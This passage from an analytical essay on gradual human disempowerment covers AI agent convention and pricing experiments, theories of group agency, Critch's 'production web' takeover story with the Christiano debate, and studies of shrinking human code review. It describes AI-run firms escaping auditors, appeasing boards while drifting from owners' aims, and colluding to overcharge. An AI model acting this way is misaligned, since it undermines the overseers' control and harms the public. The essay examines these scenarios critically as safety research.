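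In a reply to that paper, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) asked models whether they were facing one player or a whole population. The models always answered that they were facing one player. If agents believed this and stuck rigidly to the first letter that worked, different pairs would have settled on different letters, which would hinder a group-wide convention. Familiarity with the game may well explain why agents repeat a success, but it explains much less well why a group of 24 should agree on M, or why some Llama 3.1 groups agreed on the weaker letter and later abandoned it without any outside push.

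In the original study, the researchers also tested replacement directly by putting in agents that always played the losing letter and counting how many it took to overturn the convention. The lowest share was 2% with one model, or a single agent in a group of 48, and the highest was 67% with another. Replacing one ordinary copy with another should make no difference, but replacing it with an agent that always plays the losing letter may or may not overturn the convention, depending on the model and on which letter the group has adopted.

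### Telling a group from a crowd

Agents that share a model and receive the same news may move together without coordinating. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for a way to distinguish this from coordination. In his game, ten agents each propose a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents do not see one another's guesses or know how many others there are, and they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react in the same way, the total swings between too high and too low, so they have to take on different roles to reach the target.

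Riedl's test relies on *synergy*, meaning information that several sources give only in combination. Suppose that a hallway light is on exactly when its two switches point in different directions. One switch on its own tells you nothing about the light, and the two together tell you everything. Two thermometers in the same room are the opposite case, because the second mostly repeats the first. One of his measures compares the group with its members:

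Ψ = I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + … + I(X₁₀ now; V next)]

I(A; B) is how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. V is the group's error, and each X is one agent's guess. If Ψ is positive, the group's present error predicts its next error better than the separate contributions of the members' guesses do. Riedl then shuffled the records, for example by shifting agents' guesses in time relative to one another, to test whether equally high values of Ψ would occur by chance.

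*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) summarises the results. Even agents given only the rules of the game showed synergy, but their behaviour was not aligned in any stable way. Giving each agent a personality produced steady differences between them. Stable coordination appeared only when agents were also instructed to think about what the others might do. Synergy and overlap between the agents predicted success only in combination.

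Riedl and Rosas propose that a system's behaviour should count as emergent only if it carries synergistic information about the outcomes that matter for the task. This standard is useful for assessing claims about teamwork, but it can't be used to tell whether anyone chose an outcome. Riedl's successful groups hit a target that every member was aiming for, after a researcher had found wording that helped them. Unchosen outcomes can also occur without synergy. If every bank bought the same lending model, the same people might be refused loans everywhere, which could be a serious loss of influence for them.

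Synergy may even reduce the kind of persistence that worries Critch, in which a robust process continues no matter which agents carry out its parts. Riedl and Rosas note that information that depends on several parts together can disappear when one part fails, whereas repeated information survives. A closely coordinated team of specialists may therefore be harder to keep going after losing a member than a group of interchangeable copies.

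### From small systems to whole societies

Adding agents weakened unchosen outcomes in some experiments and made little difference in another, so an outcome produced by ten agents will not necessarily be larger with ten million. In the simulations by Calvano and colleagues, the profit gain fell from 85% with two firms to 64% with three and 56% with four, and it also dropped when a firm kept entering and leaving the market. In Riedl's game, each additional member lowered a group's odds of success by about 8%. Letter conventions, however, formed about as readily among 200 agents as among 24. Patterns that depend on keeping track of particular rivals seem to weaken as the number of agents grows, while patterns that spread by repeating whatever worked last time may not. Extending these results to an economy therefore requires identifying which kind of pattern is involved.

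Every group in the conventions study consisted of copies of a single model, paired at random, whereas people have different histories and mostly deal with those they know. The study is therefore a weak guide to human culture, but it may be a better guide to an economy in which thousands of companies rent the same few models.

The lesson that carries over best is that checking AI systems one at a time, however carefully, will miss some of what they do together. A pricing agent that follows its instructions can help to overcharge customers, and a model that looks neutral on its own can bias a group. This supports one part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, that an institution can go wrong even when each AI system in it does what somebody asked.

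The experiments offer much less support for the claim that people could not correct the outcomes. Someone outside the system could always intervene by ending the simulation, halting trading for five seconds or rewriting an instruction. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with a society in which the outsiders have come to rely on the systems they would need to correct, and no experiment with letters or simulated prices puts anyone in that position. The petrol stations come closest, since their owners profited from the software and motorists had to buy fuel somewhere, but the German parliament could still have banned the software.

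## When a structure is an agent and when it is only a process

A German petrol brand presumably buys pricing software to earn more, and it could drop the software if its margins fell. It sounds natural to say that the brand wanted higher margins, but much odder to say that a local market did, even though margins in markets with two stations rose only when both stations used the software. Lukes and Lazar reserve "power" for agents, so they could say that the brand has power but not that the market does. Their position therefore depends on whether we can distinguish an organisation with aims from a pattern without any.

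### How a group can disagree with its members

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit use the term *group agent* for an organisation that forms and acts on its own judgements and aims, which do not reduce in any simple way to those of its members. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) argues that any agent must have states that represent how things are, have states that represent how it would like them to be, and be able to act on its surroundings based on both. In a company, sales forecasts can serve as beliefs and board targets as desires. Pedestrians on a street have nothing comparable as a group. List also excludes workers on strike, who act together but remain, in his view, separate agents.

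The *discursive dilemma* shows why "the company wants" cannot always be read as shorthand for what its directors want. Suppose three judges must decide whether a builder owes a customer damages. By law, he is liable only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the builder break it? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
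| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority's answers contradict one another. If the court votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them, it finds the builder liable, although two of the three judges think he is not. If it votes on liability alone, it finds him not liable but cannot justify the verdict, because one majority accepts that there was a contract and another accepts that he broke it.

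A third condition can widen the gap. Suppose the customer must also have sued in time, and each judge rejects a different condition. Every condition then passes by two votes to one, and a court that decides the case from those votes holds the builder liable although no judge believes he is.

The court's verdict still depends entirely on the judges' votes, but nobody could work it out from their opinions about liability alone. In 2002, List and Pettit proved that this problem is not limited to majority voting. For connected questions like these, no procedure that treats all members alike and all questions alike can always turn consistent individual answers into complete and consistent group answers.

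A company faces the same problem over time. In January its board resolves to enter any country where demand is high and costs are low. In March it votes that demand in Chile is high, and in June that costs there are low. By then, two of the three directors may oppose going to Chile, each for a different reason. If the company stands by its votes, it goes anyway. If it drops them whenever the directors dislike the result, suppliers and lenders will soon learn that its resolutions mean little.

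The dilemma shows that a group's judgement can differ from its members' judgements, but not how often this happens. On most questions, a majority of the directors probably agree with what their company does, and then the shorthand is accurate enough. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts List and Pettit's theory with an account drawn from the psychologist Michael Tomasello, which starts from how individuals evolved to synchronise their intentions. That account may suit strikes and hunting parties better than a court bound by its own earlier rulings.

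### Processes that continue whoever takes part

Critch describes "robust agent-agnostic processes", which continue even if one participant is disturbed, and regardless of who performs each step. Such a process needs no judgements or aims of its own. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he suggests that it probably keeps going because some control loop corrects departures from its course. Competition can be such a loop. If AI companies compete by cutting back on safety, a company that keeps its standards falls behind and has less influence on what the industry does next, so the cutting continues although no one supervises it. Critch adds that there have also been races to the top and to the middle, so we can't tell which way a particular industry will go just from the fact that its companies compete.

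He advises against calling these processes agents because he thinks it would confuse more than it would help. For readers who want to do so anyway, he sketches an informal definition under which a process is an agent if it spans several agents and tends to keep working when someone interferes with one of them. That seems too generous, because a process can continue despite interference without having a goal, as a river does when it flows around a fallen tree.

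Critch's example of a group walking to a restaurant is less clear-cut than the river. If the walkers heard that the restaurant had closed, they would turn round, so their route depends on what it will get them. A process can therefore be robust and agent-agnostic and also have a purpose. A corporation that has pursued profit for a century while replacing all its staff several times fits both Critch's description and List's. It is harder to tell whether a system as a whole has aims beyond those of the people in it.

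### Predicting and intervening

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a practical test, which he called the *intentional stance*. We assume that a system has beliefs and desires, work out what a rational agent with them would do, and see whether this helps us predict what the system does. Physics works better for a volcano, and for an alarm clock it is enough to know what its designer built it to do. Assuming that a chess player wants to win helps a great deal in predicting her moves.

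For Dennett, any system that we can usefully predict in this way is an agent by definition, whereas List treats successful prediction only as good evidence that a system meets his three conditions. List argues that economists and political scientists cannot explain firms and states without attributing aims to them, and that this gives us a provisional reason to believe the aims are real, much as physicists believe in gravity because their explanations need it. One could object that we could explain a company without its aims if we had a complete record of every employee's thoughts, but we could perhaps also explain an employee without her aims if we had a complete record of her neurons.

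Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose an experimental test in *Discovering Agents*. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water perfectly, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider. A firm would probably change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

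Their simplest example is a mouse on the middle square of three. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, and one time in four it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose a researcher makes the ice worse, so that the mouse slips three times in four. The two figures change places, and a mouse that has learned about the new ice should choose left.

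Kenton and colleagues represent such changes by pairing each ordinary variable, such as the mouse's position, with a *mechanism* variable that describes how it comes about. The slipperiness of the ice and the mouse's rule for choosing are both mechanisms. If changing the ice changes the rule, the choice is a decision. To find out what the decision is for, the researcher arranges for the cheese to arrive regardless of where the mouse stands, then changes the ice again. If the mouse no longer adapts, its position was only a means of getting cheese.

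The result of the test may depend on how much of the system we include. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. The thermostat alone fails the test, but the thermostat and its designers together pass, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known what the heater would do. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about many AI systems trained by trial and error, which adapt only if someone retrains them. Present-day language models are often different, because they can adapt when a user tells them that a command now does something else.

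The causal test's result also depends on the choice of variables. Kenton and colleagues describe a learning system that counts as two agents in a detailed model and as one in a coarser model, and they regard both models as accurate. They acknowledge that their procedure wrongly merges a person and a robot into a single agent when the two share exactly the same goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises the more basic objection that one can write essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent only in the version that has them. The paper also describes the procedure as theoretical rather than practical. For institutions, then, the causal test works best as a disciplined thought experiment.

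### An airline, an arms race and the market for chairs

An airline whose busiest route faces a new high-speed railway passes both tests. Anyone who assumes that the airline wants profit can predict, without knowing who works there, that it will cut fares, and cut flights if that fails. It would also probably stop cutting fares if it learned that cheaper tickets no longer brought in passengers.

But each manager might be adapting for her own reasons, while the company as a whole has no aim. To check, we can change how an action affects the company while keeping its effect on each employee the same. Suppose the route now loses money on every passenger, but its manager still earns a bonus for each ticket sold. If headquarters notices and rewrites the bonus, the airline is acting as an agent. If the planes keep flying at a loss for years because every department is meeting its own targets, the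 airline is behaving like a process on this matter, though it may still be an agent on others, such as setting fares.

An arms race gives a different result. Political scientists often modelled the Cold War as a game between two rational players, the United States and the Soviet Union, and attributing aims to each state helps explain what it built. Attributing a further aim to the race, such as a desire for more weapons, explains nothing more. It would also make it harder to explain why the two states later agreed to large cuts, and why the race did not resist those cuts as a separate agent would.

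Suppose warning systems become so unreliable that every new missile makes both countries less safe, although either would still be worse off if it alone stopped building. Both would probably keep building, so the race would stay on the same course even though its overall effects had changed. New governments in the same position might well do the same, so the race is robust and agent-agnostic without being an agent.

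Markets are harder to classify because prices respond to so much. When timber becomes scarce, chairs become more expensive, and the price carries information that no single buyer has. A market therefore comes close to meeting List's condition about representing how things are, but it has nothing that plays the part of a desire. If a new varnish poisoned rivers so badly that each chair did more harm than good, the price of chairs and the number sold might not change at all unless someone made the manufacturers pay for the damage. A tax on the varnish would change both, but it would work through what each manufacturer and buyer stood to lose.

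As with the thermostat, the answer could reverse if we draw the boundary more widely. If a government rewrote a market's rules whenever the market did harm, the two together would adapt to their own effects. In these terms, people who worry about gradual disempowerment fear that the wider system would stop adapting on people's behalf while the market inside it kept running.

### Corporations as artificial agents

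In his 2023 book "The Handover", the political theorist David Runciman treats modern states and corporations as artificial decision-makers that people created centuries before AI. Leggett's 2021 paper "Feeding the Beast" goes further and suggests that corporate capitalism may already be a superintelligent machine that threatens humanity. The tests above support Runciman's comparison better than Leggett's, because capitalism as a whole looks more like the market for chairs than like the airline. A system can be dangerous without being an agent, but people would have to oppose it by other means.

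List reaches a similar view from the philosophy of mind. If agency depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of, it can run on biological, electronic or social "hardware". On this view, a group agent is a special case of AI with people as its parts. Corporations also build and deploy AI systems, as the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* points out, so they already help to shape the other kind of artificial agent.

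Group agents such as companies differ from AI systems in the role people play. As List explains, people make up a group agent, whereas they usually only cause an AI system to exist. A company cannot act unless some of its members act, and a clerk who thinks an order is wrong can stall, refuse or call a newspaper. An AI system can keep running even if all the engineers who built it resign. Companies also make decisions at roughly the speed of human meetings, and nobody can duplicate a successful one overnight, while an operator can run thousands of copies of an AI system at once.

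Because of these differences, people's experience of living with corporations is weak evidence that they will learn to live with powerful AI. Much of what has made corporations tolerable may come from the people inside them. A company that replaces its staff with AI systems is therefore less reassuring, even though it is a better example of an artificial agent. Critch's story, which belongs with the argument about competition, describes the extreme case, in which companies eventually operate without people.

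Such a company would also be hard to judge from outside. *A Phylogeny of Agents* imagines a fully automated firm that one could describe as a market of ideas and goods, a system that predicts its surroundings, or a single maximiser. The firm could count as aligned under one description and misaligned under another. An inspector who treated it as a maximiser might approve it after checking its stated objective, while one who treated it as a market might find its departments rewarding one another for something nobody had asked for.

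### Agents made of other agents

A company can be an agent while its employees are agents too, and their aims may conflict. Before *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared, its first author, Jan Kulveit, was already working on this problem. In *Hierarchical Agency*, a conversation with the AI model Claude that he published in November 2024, he describes superagents composed of subagents, such as a state and its citizens. Game theory mostly covers relations between agents on the same level. His research group, the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, wants to study the "vertical" relations between a composite agent and its parts.

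Kulveit thinks no good mathematical theory of these relations exists yet. He wants one that represents the company and the employee as the same type of object, each with something like beliefs and goals. A model in which agents vote and produce a contract would not meet this requirement, because a contract is not an agent. The theory should also express conflict between levels, including cases in which a superagent gains agency by reducing that of its subagents. For instance, a company might aim to make its employees more loyal. If it succeeded, it would pursue its goals more effectively, but the employees might become less able to pursue their own.

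A theory like this could define disempowerment by a structure more exactly, but Kulveit has not produced one. He admits that he has no satisfactory answer to what separates a real superagent from a collection of agents, and in practice he falls back on Dennett's test. A commenter on his post doubted that a single formalism was the right goal, since researchers who study economies and nations usually combine several tools, each for a different part.

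The AI researcher Richard Ngo approaches the problem through bargaining. His post *Coalitional agency* treats companies and countries as coalitions of smaller agents, an idea that he describes as speculative. In later work he considers how two agents could merge into one. Suppose Ana and Ben each value cake strictly in proportion to how much they get, and they form a joint agent that maximises a weighted sum of their interests:

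w × (Ana's cake) + (1 − w) × (Ben's cake)

The joint agent gives Ana everything if w is above a half and Ben everything if w is below a half. At a half, it is indifferent between all divisions, so the smallest bribe could tip it either way. No choice of w makes it prefer an equal split. This result assumes that the tenth slice is worth as much as the first. If people tire of cake, a weighted sum can favour sharing. Ngo's broader point is that members need a way to protect their interests after they join.

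Ngo therefore suggests that coalitions agree on procedures that each member does best to follow honestly, such as letting one person cut the cake and the other choose. But a procedure may have no beliefs or goals of its own. He hopes to show that well-designed procedures would have something like them, for example by using an internal prediction market's prices as beliefs and vote results as goals. If he is right, whether a group counts as an agent would depend heavily on its internal rules, as it did with the three judges.

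### What each mistake costs

Someone who mistakes a process for a schemer will look for a culprit. Voters may demand the resignation of a chief executive whose company cut its safety team, but the successor may face the same rivals and make the same cuts. Critch thinks it could even be harder to act on particular companies or AI systems than to change the structure around them. In his restaurant example, persuading the whole group to go elsewhere is sometimes easier than persuading one member to leave it. Nobody can threaten or bargain with a process such as an arms race, only with the states in it.

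The opposite mistake is to excuse an organisation that could have acted differently. In March 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off the Belgian coast, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found the ferry company careless at every level, yet the courts treated the deaths almost as if a storm had caused them. As List recounts, they held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm, partly because the law did not treat the company itself as a responsible agent.

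List calls this shortfall a responsibility gap, and *Group Responsibility* (List 2019) defends holding certain organisations responsible in their own right, in civil and even criminal law. A court can seize a company's assets or withdraw its licence, but it cannot penalise a process such as the weather. To stop executives from hiding behind the company, List would also hold people responsible for their parts in carrying out, authorising or designing what the organisation did. In 2007, the United Kingdom created an offence of corporate manslaughter that depends on how senior managers organised the company's activities, so prosecutors no longer have to prove that one senior person was guilty.

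The ferry company could also have been an agent inside a process. If competition had been pushing every operator to spend less time in port, punishing one of them would have left its rivals under the same pressure. A rule requiring warning lights for the bow doors would have applied to them all.

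## Competition and the pressure to remove people from decisions

Competition could remove human review of decisions from an industry in the same way that it can remove safety checks from ferries. A ferry whose crew stays in port to check the bow doors makes fewer crossings than a rival that sails at once. If passengers and regulators don't notice the difference, the rival earns more from each ship and can afford more ships. The share of crossings made without a check then rises, even if every operator would prefer that everyone checked.

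### Selection among organisations

Suppose forty insurers each have a person read every claim before paying or refusing it. One insurer then lets an AI system settle claims alone. That insurer saves on salaries, pays most customers within minutes and cuts its premiums, so customers leave the other thirty-nine. Even if the managers of those companies still believe in human review and keep practising it, the AI system settles a growing share of the country's claims because the company that uses it is growing.

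This is selection, which can change the make-up of a population without changing any of its members. In real industries the members also change, because managers copy successful rivals and owners replace managers who refuse to do so. Both speed up the shift.

Competition can favour human review. If paying someone to read a claim costs £20 and prevents £30 of mistaken payments on average, insurers that keep their readers have lower costs, and competition protects the review. But the readers may mainly catch claims that the software would wrongly refuse. The claimants then benefit, while the insurer pays for both the reader and the claim. Competition therefore tends to remove review that costs the company more than it saves, whatever its value to anyone else. A court that made insurers pay heavily for wrongful refusals could make this review profitable to keep, without changing what any manager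 believes.

Competition would take decisions away from people in general only if dropping human review gave organisations an advantage large and lasting enough to matter. Organisations would also have to fail to agree to keep review, and governments would have to fail to require it. The review must also have protected something that the AI systems would not protect on their own.

### How large an advantage it takes

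Suppose that companies without human review start with 1% of a market and grow by 30% a year, while companies that keep it grow by 10%. Each year, the size of the first group relative to the second is multiplied by 1.30/1.10, or about 1.18. The two groups are equal after t years, when

(1/99) × (1.30/1.10)^t = 1

which gives t = ln 99 / ln(1.30/1.10), or about 28 years. If the companies without review grow by 11% instead of 30%, the same calculation gives about 500 years.

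| Yearly growth without review (10% with it) | Share after 10 years | Share after 30 years | Years to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 60% | 28 |
| 20% | 2.4% | 12% | 53 |
| 11% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 508 |

Even in the fastest case, 95% of the market is still under human review after ten years, so someone studying it then might see little to worry about. The companies that keep review are also growing, and by the time they have lost half the market, they are about fourteen times their original size. A relative loss of influence can therefore go unnoticed as wealth rises.

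The advantage also has to last. If it disappears after ten years, the companies without review stay at about 5% of the market. It could disappear because the other companies find a way to review decisions as quickly as their rivals make them, or because they drop review themselves. A researcher who measured only growth rates could not tell which had happened.

The 500-year figure shows that "those who keep review fall behind" can be true and hardly matter, since there would be plenty of time for a new law, a recession or a change in what customers want to alter the outcome. It is not a forecast, because no market keeps the same growth rates for that long.

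### When competition leaves little choice

In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe explained when competition makes a technology's effects hard to resist. Scholars mostly use the term "technological determinism", roughly the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society, to criticise other people's work. Many of them prefer to study how particular groups decide what a technology is for. Dafoe argued that both approaches can be valid, depending mainly on the scale of the analysis. The nurses in one hospital may refuse a new scheduling system or adapt it to their own purposes. But over decades and across many hospitals, their refusal might make little difference if hospitals that adopt the system take over those that don't.

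Dafoe's theory of *military–economic adaptationism* holds that economic and military competition confines the joint development of societies and their technologies to certain paths. People should therefore have more choice where rivalry is weak, or where the technology gives no edge in what the rivals are competing for. A water company with a monopoly, for example, can keep a slow complaints panel for decades. Dafoe treated the mechanism as a special case of a broader theory of selection, in which people's values can also influence what is selected. If customers insisted on having a person read their claims, and paid for it, competition among the forty insurers would favour those that employed people to read them.

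States can face harsher competition than companies, because no government above them can enforce an agreement and a state that falls behind may lose a war. In *Institutional selection in international relations*, Spruyt (1994) attributes part of the success of sovereign territorial states to this competition. Their rulers rationalised the economy, for example by standardising weights and measures. This went along with a greater capacity to wage war and gave these states an advantage over other forms of organisation. "Anarchy as Architect", by Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), examines competitive pressure, technology and the internal structure of states. Political scientists use "anarchy" to mean the lack of any authority above states.

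Foreign rivalry explains only part of this pressure, though. Rulers want more revenue in peacetime too, and better roads and telegraphs made it cheaper to govern distant provinces directly, even without a foreign threat. A government might likewise hand decisions to AI systems to save money or to weaken its own civil service, and an arms-control treaty would not prevent that.

Keeping a person in the process may not help much either. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* gives a military example in which two countries use AI systems to watch each other's arsenals. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically if they detect an attack. In the other, officers watch the screens, but they have public orders to retaliate with everything if the system reports an attack, which leaves them almost nothing to decide. In both versions, one system malfunctions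 and everyone dies.

Officers have sometimes used the little discretion they had. In 1983, Stanislav Petrov, on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre, correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm and reported it as one. Competition between states had put him under pressure to react fast, but he still had a few minutes to doubt the machine.

### The production web

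The same post contains Critch's best-known story, the "production web", in which companies gradually stop needing people. It starts with software that studies a company's cash flows and internal messages and suggests more profitable decisions to managers. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without their help, even when the staff quarrel. Companies that hold back from using it start to fall behind their competitors, so it spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces the chief executive.

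This first stage relies on selection, which would be slow if it worked only through companies that use the software growing faster than the rest. For those companies to go from 1% of a market to half of it in five years, while the rest grow by 10% a year, they would have to grow by about 176% a year. Rapid change of the kind Critch describes has to come mostly from companies copying one another. Copying is faster, but it requires thousands of boards to agree, and some of them could be slow, stubborn or under orders from a regulator. Large companies can also survive for years without being efficient.

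Next, the most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, because they negotiate faster than anyone else. Builders, utilities and suppliers of raw materials join manufacturers whose robots can make almost anything, and together they can operate without input from outside companies. One company develops software that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most of the companies have replaced all their human workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

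By this point in the story, goods are plentiful and very cheap, and people may have lost their jobs without losing anything they care about. What happens next depends on the companies' objectives. Critch loosely describes these as maximising production, but says the true objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters that developers tuned early on to yield productive business practices.

Oversight weakens next. Because human-run banks are too slow for them, the companies switch to their own digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Courts are little help because competition law is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are getting more for less. By the time people agree that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, the factories are everywhere, well defended,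 and necessary for meeting basic needs. The companies eventually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

Critch retells the story with some of the roles changed. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and how that spending benefits society. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. Shutting down the companies would mean fighting a civil war against them and the people who depend on them.

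In a much faster version, automated organisations begin by brokering deals in a new digital currency. Within about a year they are building 100,000 free houses a day, and they give homeowners cars and yachts to prevent political opposition. Governments respond more slowly than they would to a pandemic because nearly everyone is pleased.

These variations explain what it means for a process not to depend on who carries out each step. They do not test whether real economies behave this way, because Critch wrote every version and gave each the same ending. The version with active regulators is the most useful because it shows that, for regulation to fail, countries would have to be competing for the companies and unable to accept losing them. Real countries compete this way over taxes, though they have also kept expensive rules on medicines and aircraft for decades.

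### Christiano's questions and Critch's answers

In the comments under the post, Christiano accepted most of the automation it described but questioned the rest of its account. A company that served its shareholders would also automate fully, join the trading network and produce about as efficiently as possible. He asked at what point it would start to use its resources against their interests. He argued that competition implies companies will produce and save a great deal, but does not determine what people do with the proceeds. He could not see how the aim of benefiting shareholders would disappear if every machine in the company had that aim. He read the passage about opaque objectives as saying that the companies were misaligned from the start.

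Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree, and he preferred to call those companies imperfectly aligned. He warned against treating a number very close to 1 as if it were 1, because 0.9999 raised to the power of a million is practically zero.

This answer supports the idea that AI systems could satisfy their operators well enough to stay in use and still together produce bad results. It doesn't settle whether small shortfalls add up. Critch's calculation applies to a chain of a million decisions in which a single failure ruins everything. If the failures are separate and someone can repair them, the same figures give about a hundred bad decisions in a million, which many companies would consider an excellent record. So we would need to know whether each decision builds on the one before, and whether anyone is still checking.

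Christiano also asked why a loyal AI chief executive wouldn't explain to the board where things were heading. Critch replied with the case of the imaginary company, where the AI does warn the directors and they tell it to carry on with fewer meetings. This did not satisfy Christiano, who considered an AI that keeps him happy with each decision while moving ever further from what he really wants to be a standard example of misalignment. He compared it to someone who takes your belongings and will return them only if you check every day, and argued that the problem in that case is not your failure to check.

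Critch's reply shows how people could knowingly give up review without the AI deceiving them, but it does not explain why the arrangement would last once the stakes became enormous. An executive that understood its board could work at full speed all year and still insist on one long meeting before doing anything that threatened the directors' lives. One such meeting would barely slow the company down. Another participant in the discussion suggested that the disagreement might depend on how hard such check-ins are. If a few people can do one in a couple of days, the AI starts out only slightly misaligned, as Critch says. If checking the system takes a large part of the effort that went into training it, Christiano's description seems better.

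The directors in Critch's account drop their meetings because they cannot get other boards to keep theirs. Critch called this a failure of bargaining and said his stories should have made that clearer. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that people with loyal AI systems could ask those systems to work out how to cooperate. Critch's partial answer was that automated companies might bargain well over simple things, such as increasing production, but badly over complicated ones, such as protecting human values. Christiano agreed that an aligned system does not automatically bargain successfully.

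So every company could have a loyal AI and all of them could still end up where none wants to be, as in the imaginary industry. But the AI systems in the production web are brilliant negotiators, and it is hard to believe that they would fail to negotiate a pause that every board wanted. Perhaps competition law would forbid it, or one company would secretly cheat. Critch's argument requires some obstacle like these that persists as the AI systems improve.

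Carl Shulman, another researcher, thought that governments would remove the obstacle. By his figures, China and the United States, together with Japan and America's NATO allies, had roughly two-fifths of the world's economic output, and an even larger share of AI and computing. He argued that these powers were willing to regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and that if their AI advisers were honest, their leaders would learn of the danger in time to act. In 2021, Critch personally estimated the chance of a race to the bottom between two or more cultures, ending in human extinction this century, at 10% or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single AI-enabled power at about 3% at most. Some AI companies paused training in 2026 without waiting for all their rivals to do the same, so competition does not always rule out restraint,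 at least for a few weeks.

The last disagreement was about how much owners lose by caring about things besides growth. Christiano argued that they can behave almost exactly like owners who care only about growth, by investing nearly everything now and spending it later on whatever they value. Suppose he saves 95% of his income and the average owner saves 99%. He estimated that his share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of saving, the fall is closer to a third, which makes his point stronger. At 10% a year, that growth would take nearly a century. He added that taxes typically move far more than this from high savers to low savers.

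Christiano thinks that preserving human values puts a company at a disadvantage like the one in the bottom row of the growth table. Critch thinks the disadvantage could be much larger, at least early on. He accepted that supporting humans would cost very little in the long run, but he was concerned about the period in which several powers are racing. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one of them, a subculture develops that cares more about efficient business. It makes its country more productive, but it changes things too gradually for the leaders to call a meeting about it. When the other country's leaders notice, they let a similar subculture grow at home. At each step, the advantage is too small for regulators to step in.

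Christiano asked why the subculture would be more successful to begin with than people who care about human flourishing and also invest for the future. Critch suggested that the easiest way for such people to gain influence would be to copy the subculture or invest in it. He also borrowed the writer Wei Dai's idea that groups whose members all want the same thing can coordinate better than groups with mixed values. Christiano found this hard to reconcile with a web of competing companies. He argued that an American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with Chinese ones would do worse than one that sold them, and that selling them is also what would benefit America. Critch replied that two automated monopolies might still agree to charge each other less if both gained.

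Wei Dai's idea would give the less humane companies a real advantage, which might persist, but Critch never gave a concrete example of the coordination it requires. Without one, Christiano's position on cost is more convincing. But his argument applies only to people who own assets, and only if ownership still entitles them to the returns. People who live on their wages would have nothing to invest when those wages stop.

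The two did not reach agreement, but Critch accepted a summary by the AI researcher Rohin Shah that the production web needs both a failure to coordinate and a failure to align AI systems with what people intend. If people greatly reduced either failure, the story would no longer seem very plausible. This greatly weakens the production web as evidence that people could lose everything while each AI does what its operator wants. It matters less for outcomes short of extinction, because the directors who stopped meeting would have lost control of their company even if nobody had run out of oxygen.

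### Whether human review is already the bottleneck

Software companies are the best place to look for this pressure today, because they record who checks what. A programmer who wants to change a program submits a *pull request*, and a colleague normally reads it and comments before anyone merges it into the product. AI systems can now write changes much faster than colleagues can read them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to help double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Ten months later, the company had almost reached the goal and was labelling about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

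Reviewers could not keep up, because each had about twice as many pull requests as before. Within months of the announcement, automated tools were reviewing more pull requests than people were, and a growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comments. Yet the company did not have to undo or fix merged changes any more often than before. If that continues, managers have little financial reason to bring the human reviewers back, and companies in this position are the ones where competition would select against human review.

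The study shows that people did less of the checking, but not that they lost authority. An executive chose the goal and how to measure it, and he could presumably have required a human to review every change if he had accepted missing his target. The pressure came from him, and the study did not measure how much pressure he felt from competitors. The growth arithmetic would also require the company to grow faster than its rivals, and the number of merged pull requests is weak evidence of that. The researchers chose an unusually favourable site, with no limits on the use of AI tools, and consider its results closer to an upper bound than an industry average.

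They also describe how other companies pressure individuals. Shopify made effective use of AI a basic expectation of every employee, and Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. In the surveys they cite, more than 70% of developers said in 2026 that they used AI every day. Such surveys do not distinguish developers who read every line of code an AI drafts from those who approve whatever it produces.

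The nature of code reviewers' work is changing, as well as the amount. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590. Of those who answered the question, 71% agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level matters, such as a change's design and purpose, and 14% disagreed. More than half said they now spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem. This could increase people's control if they stop looking for misplaced brackets and concentrate on what the software is for.

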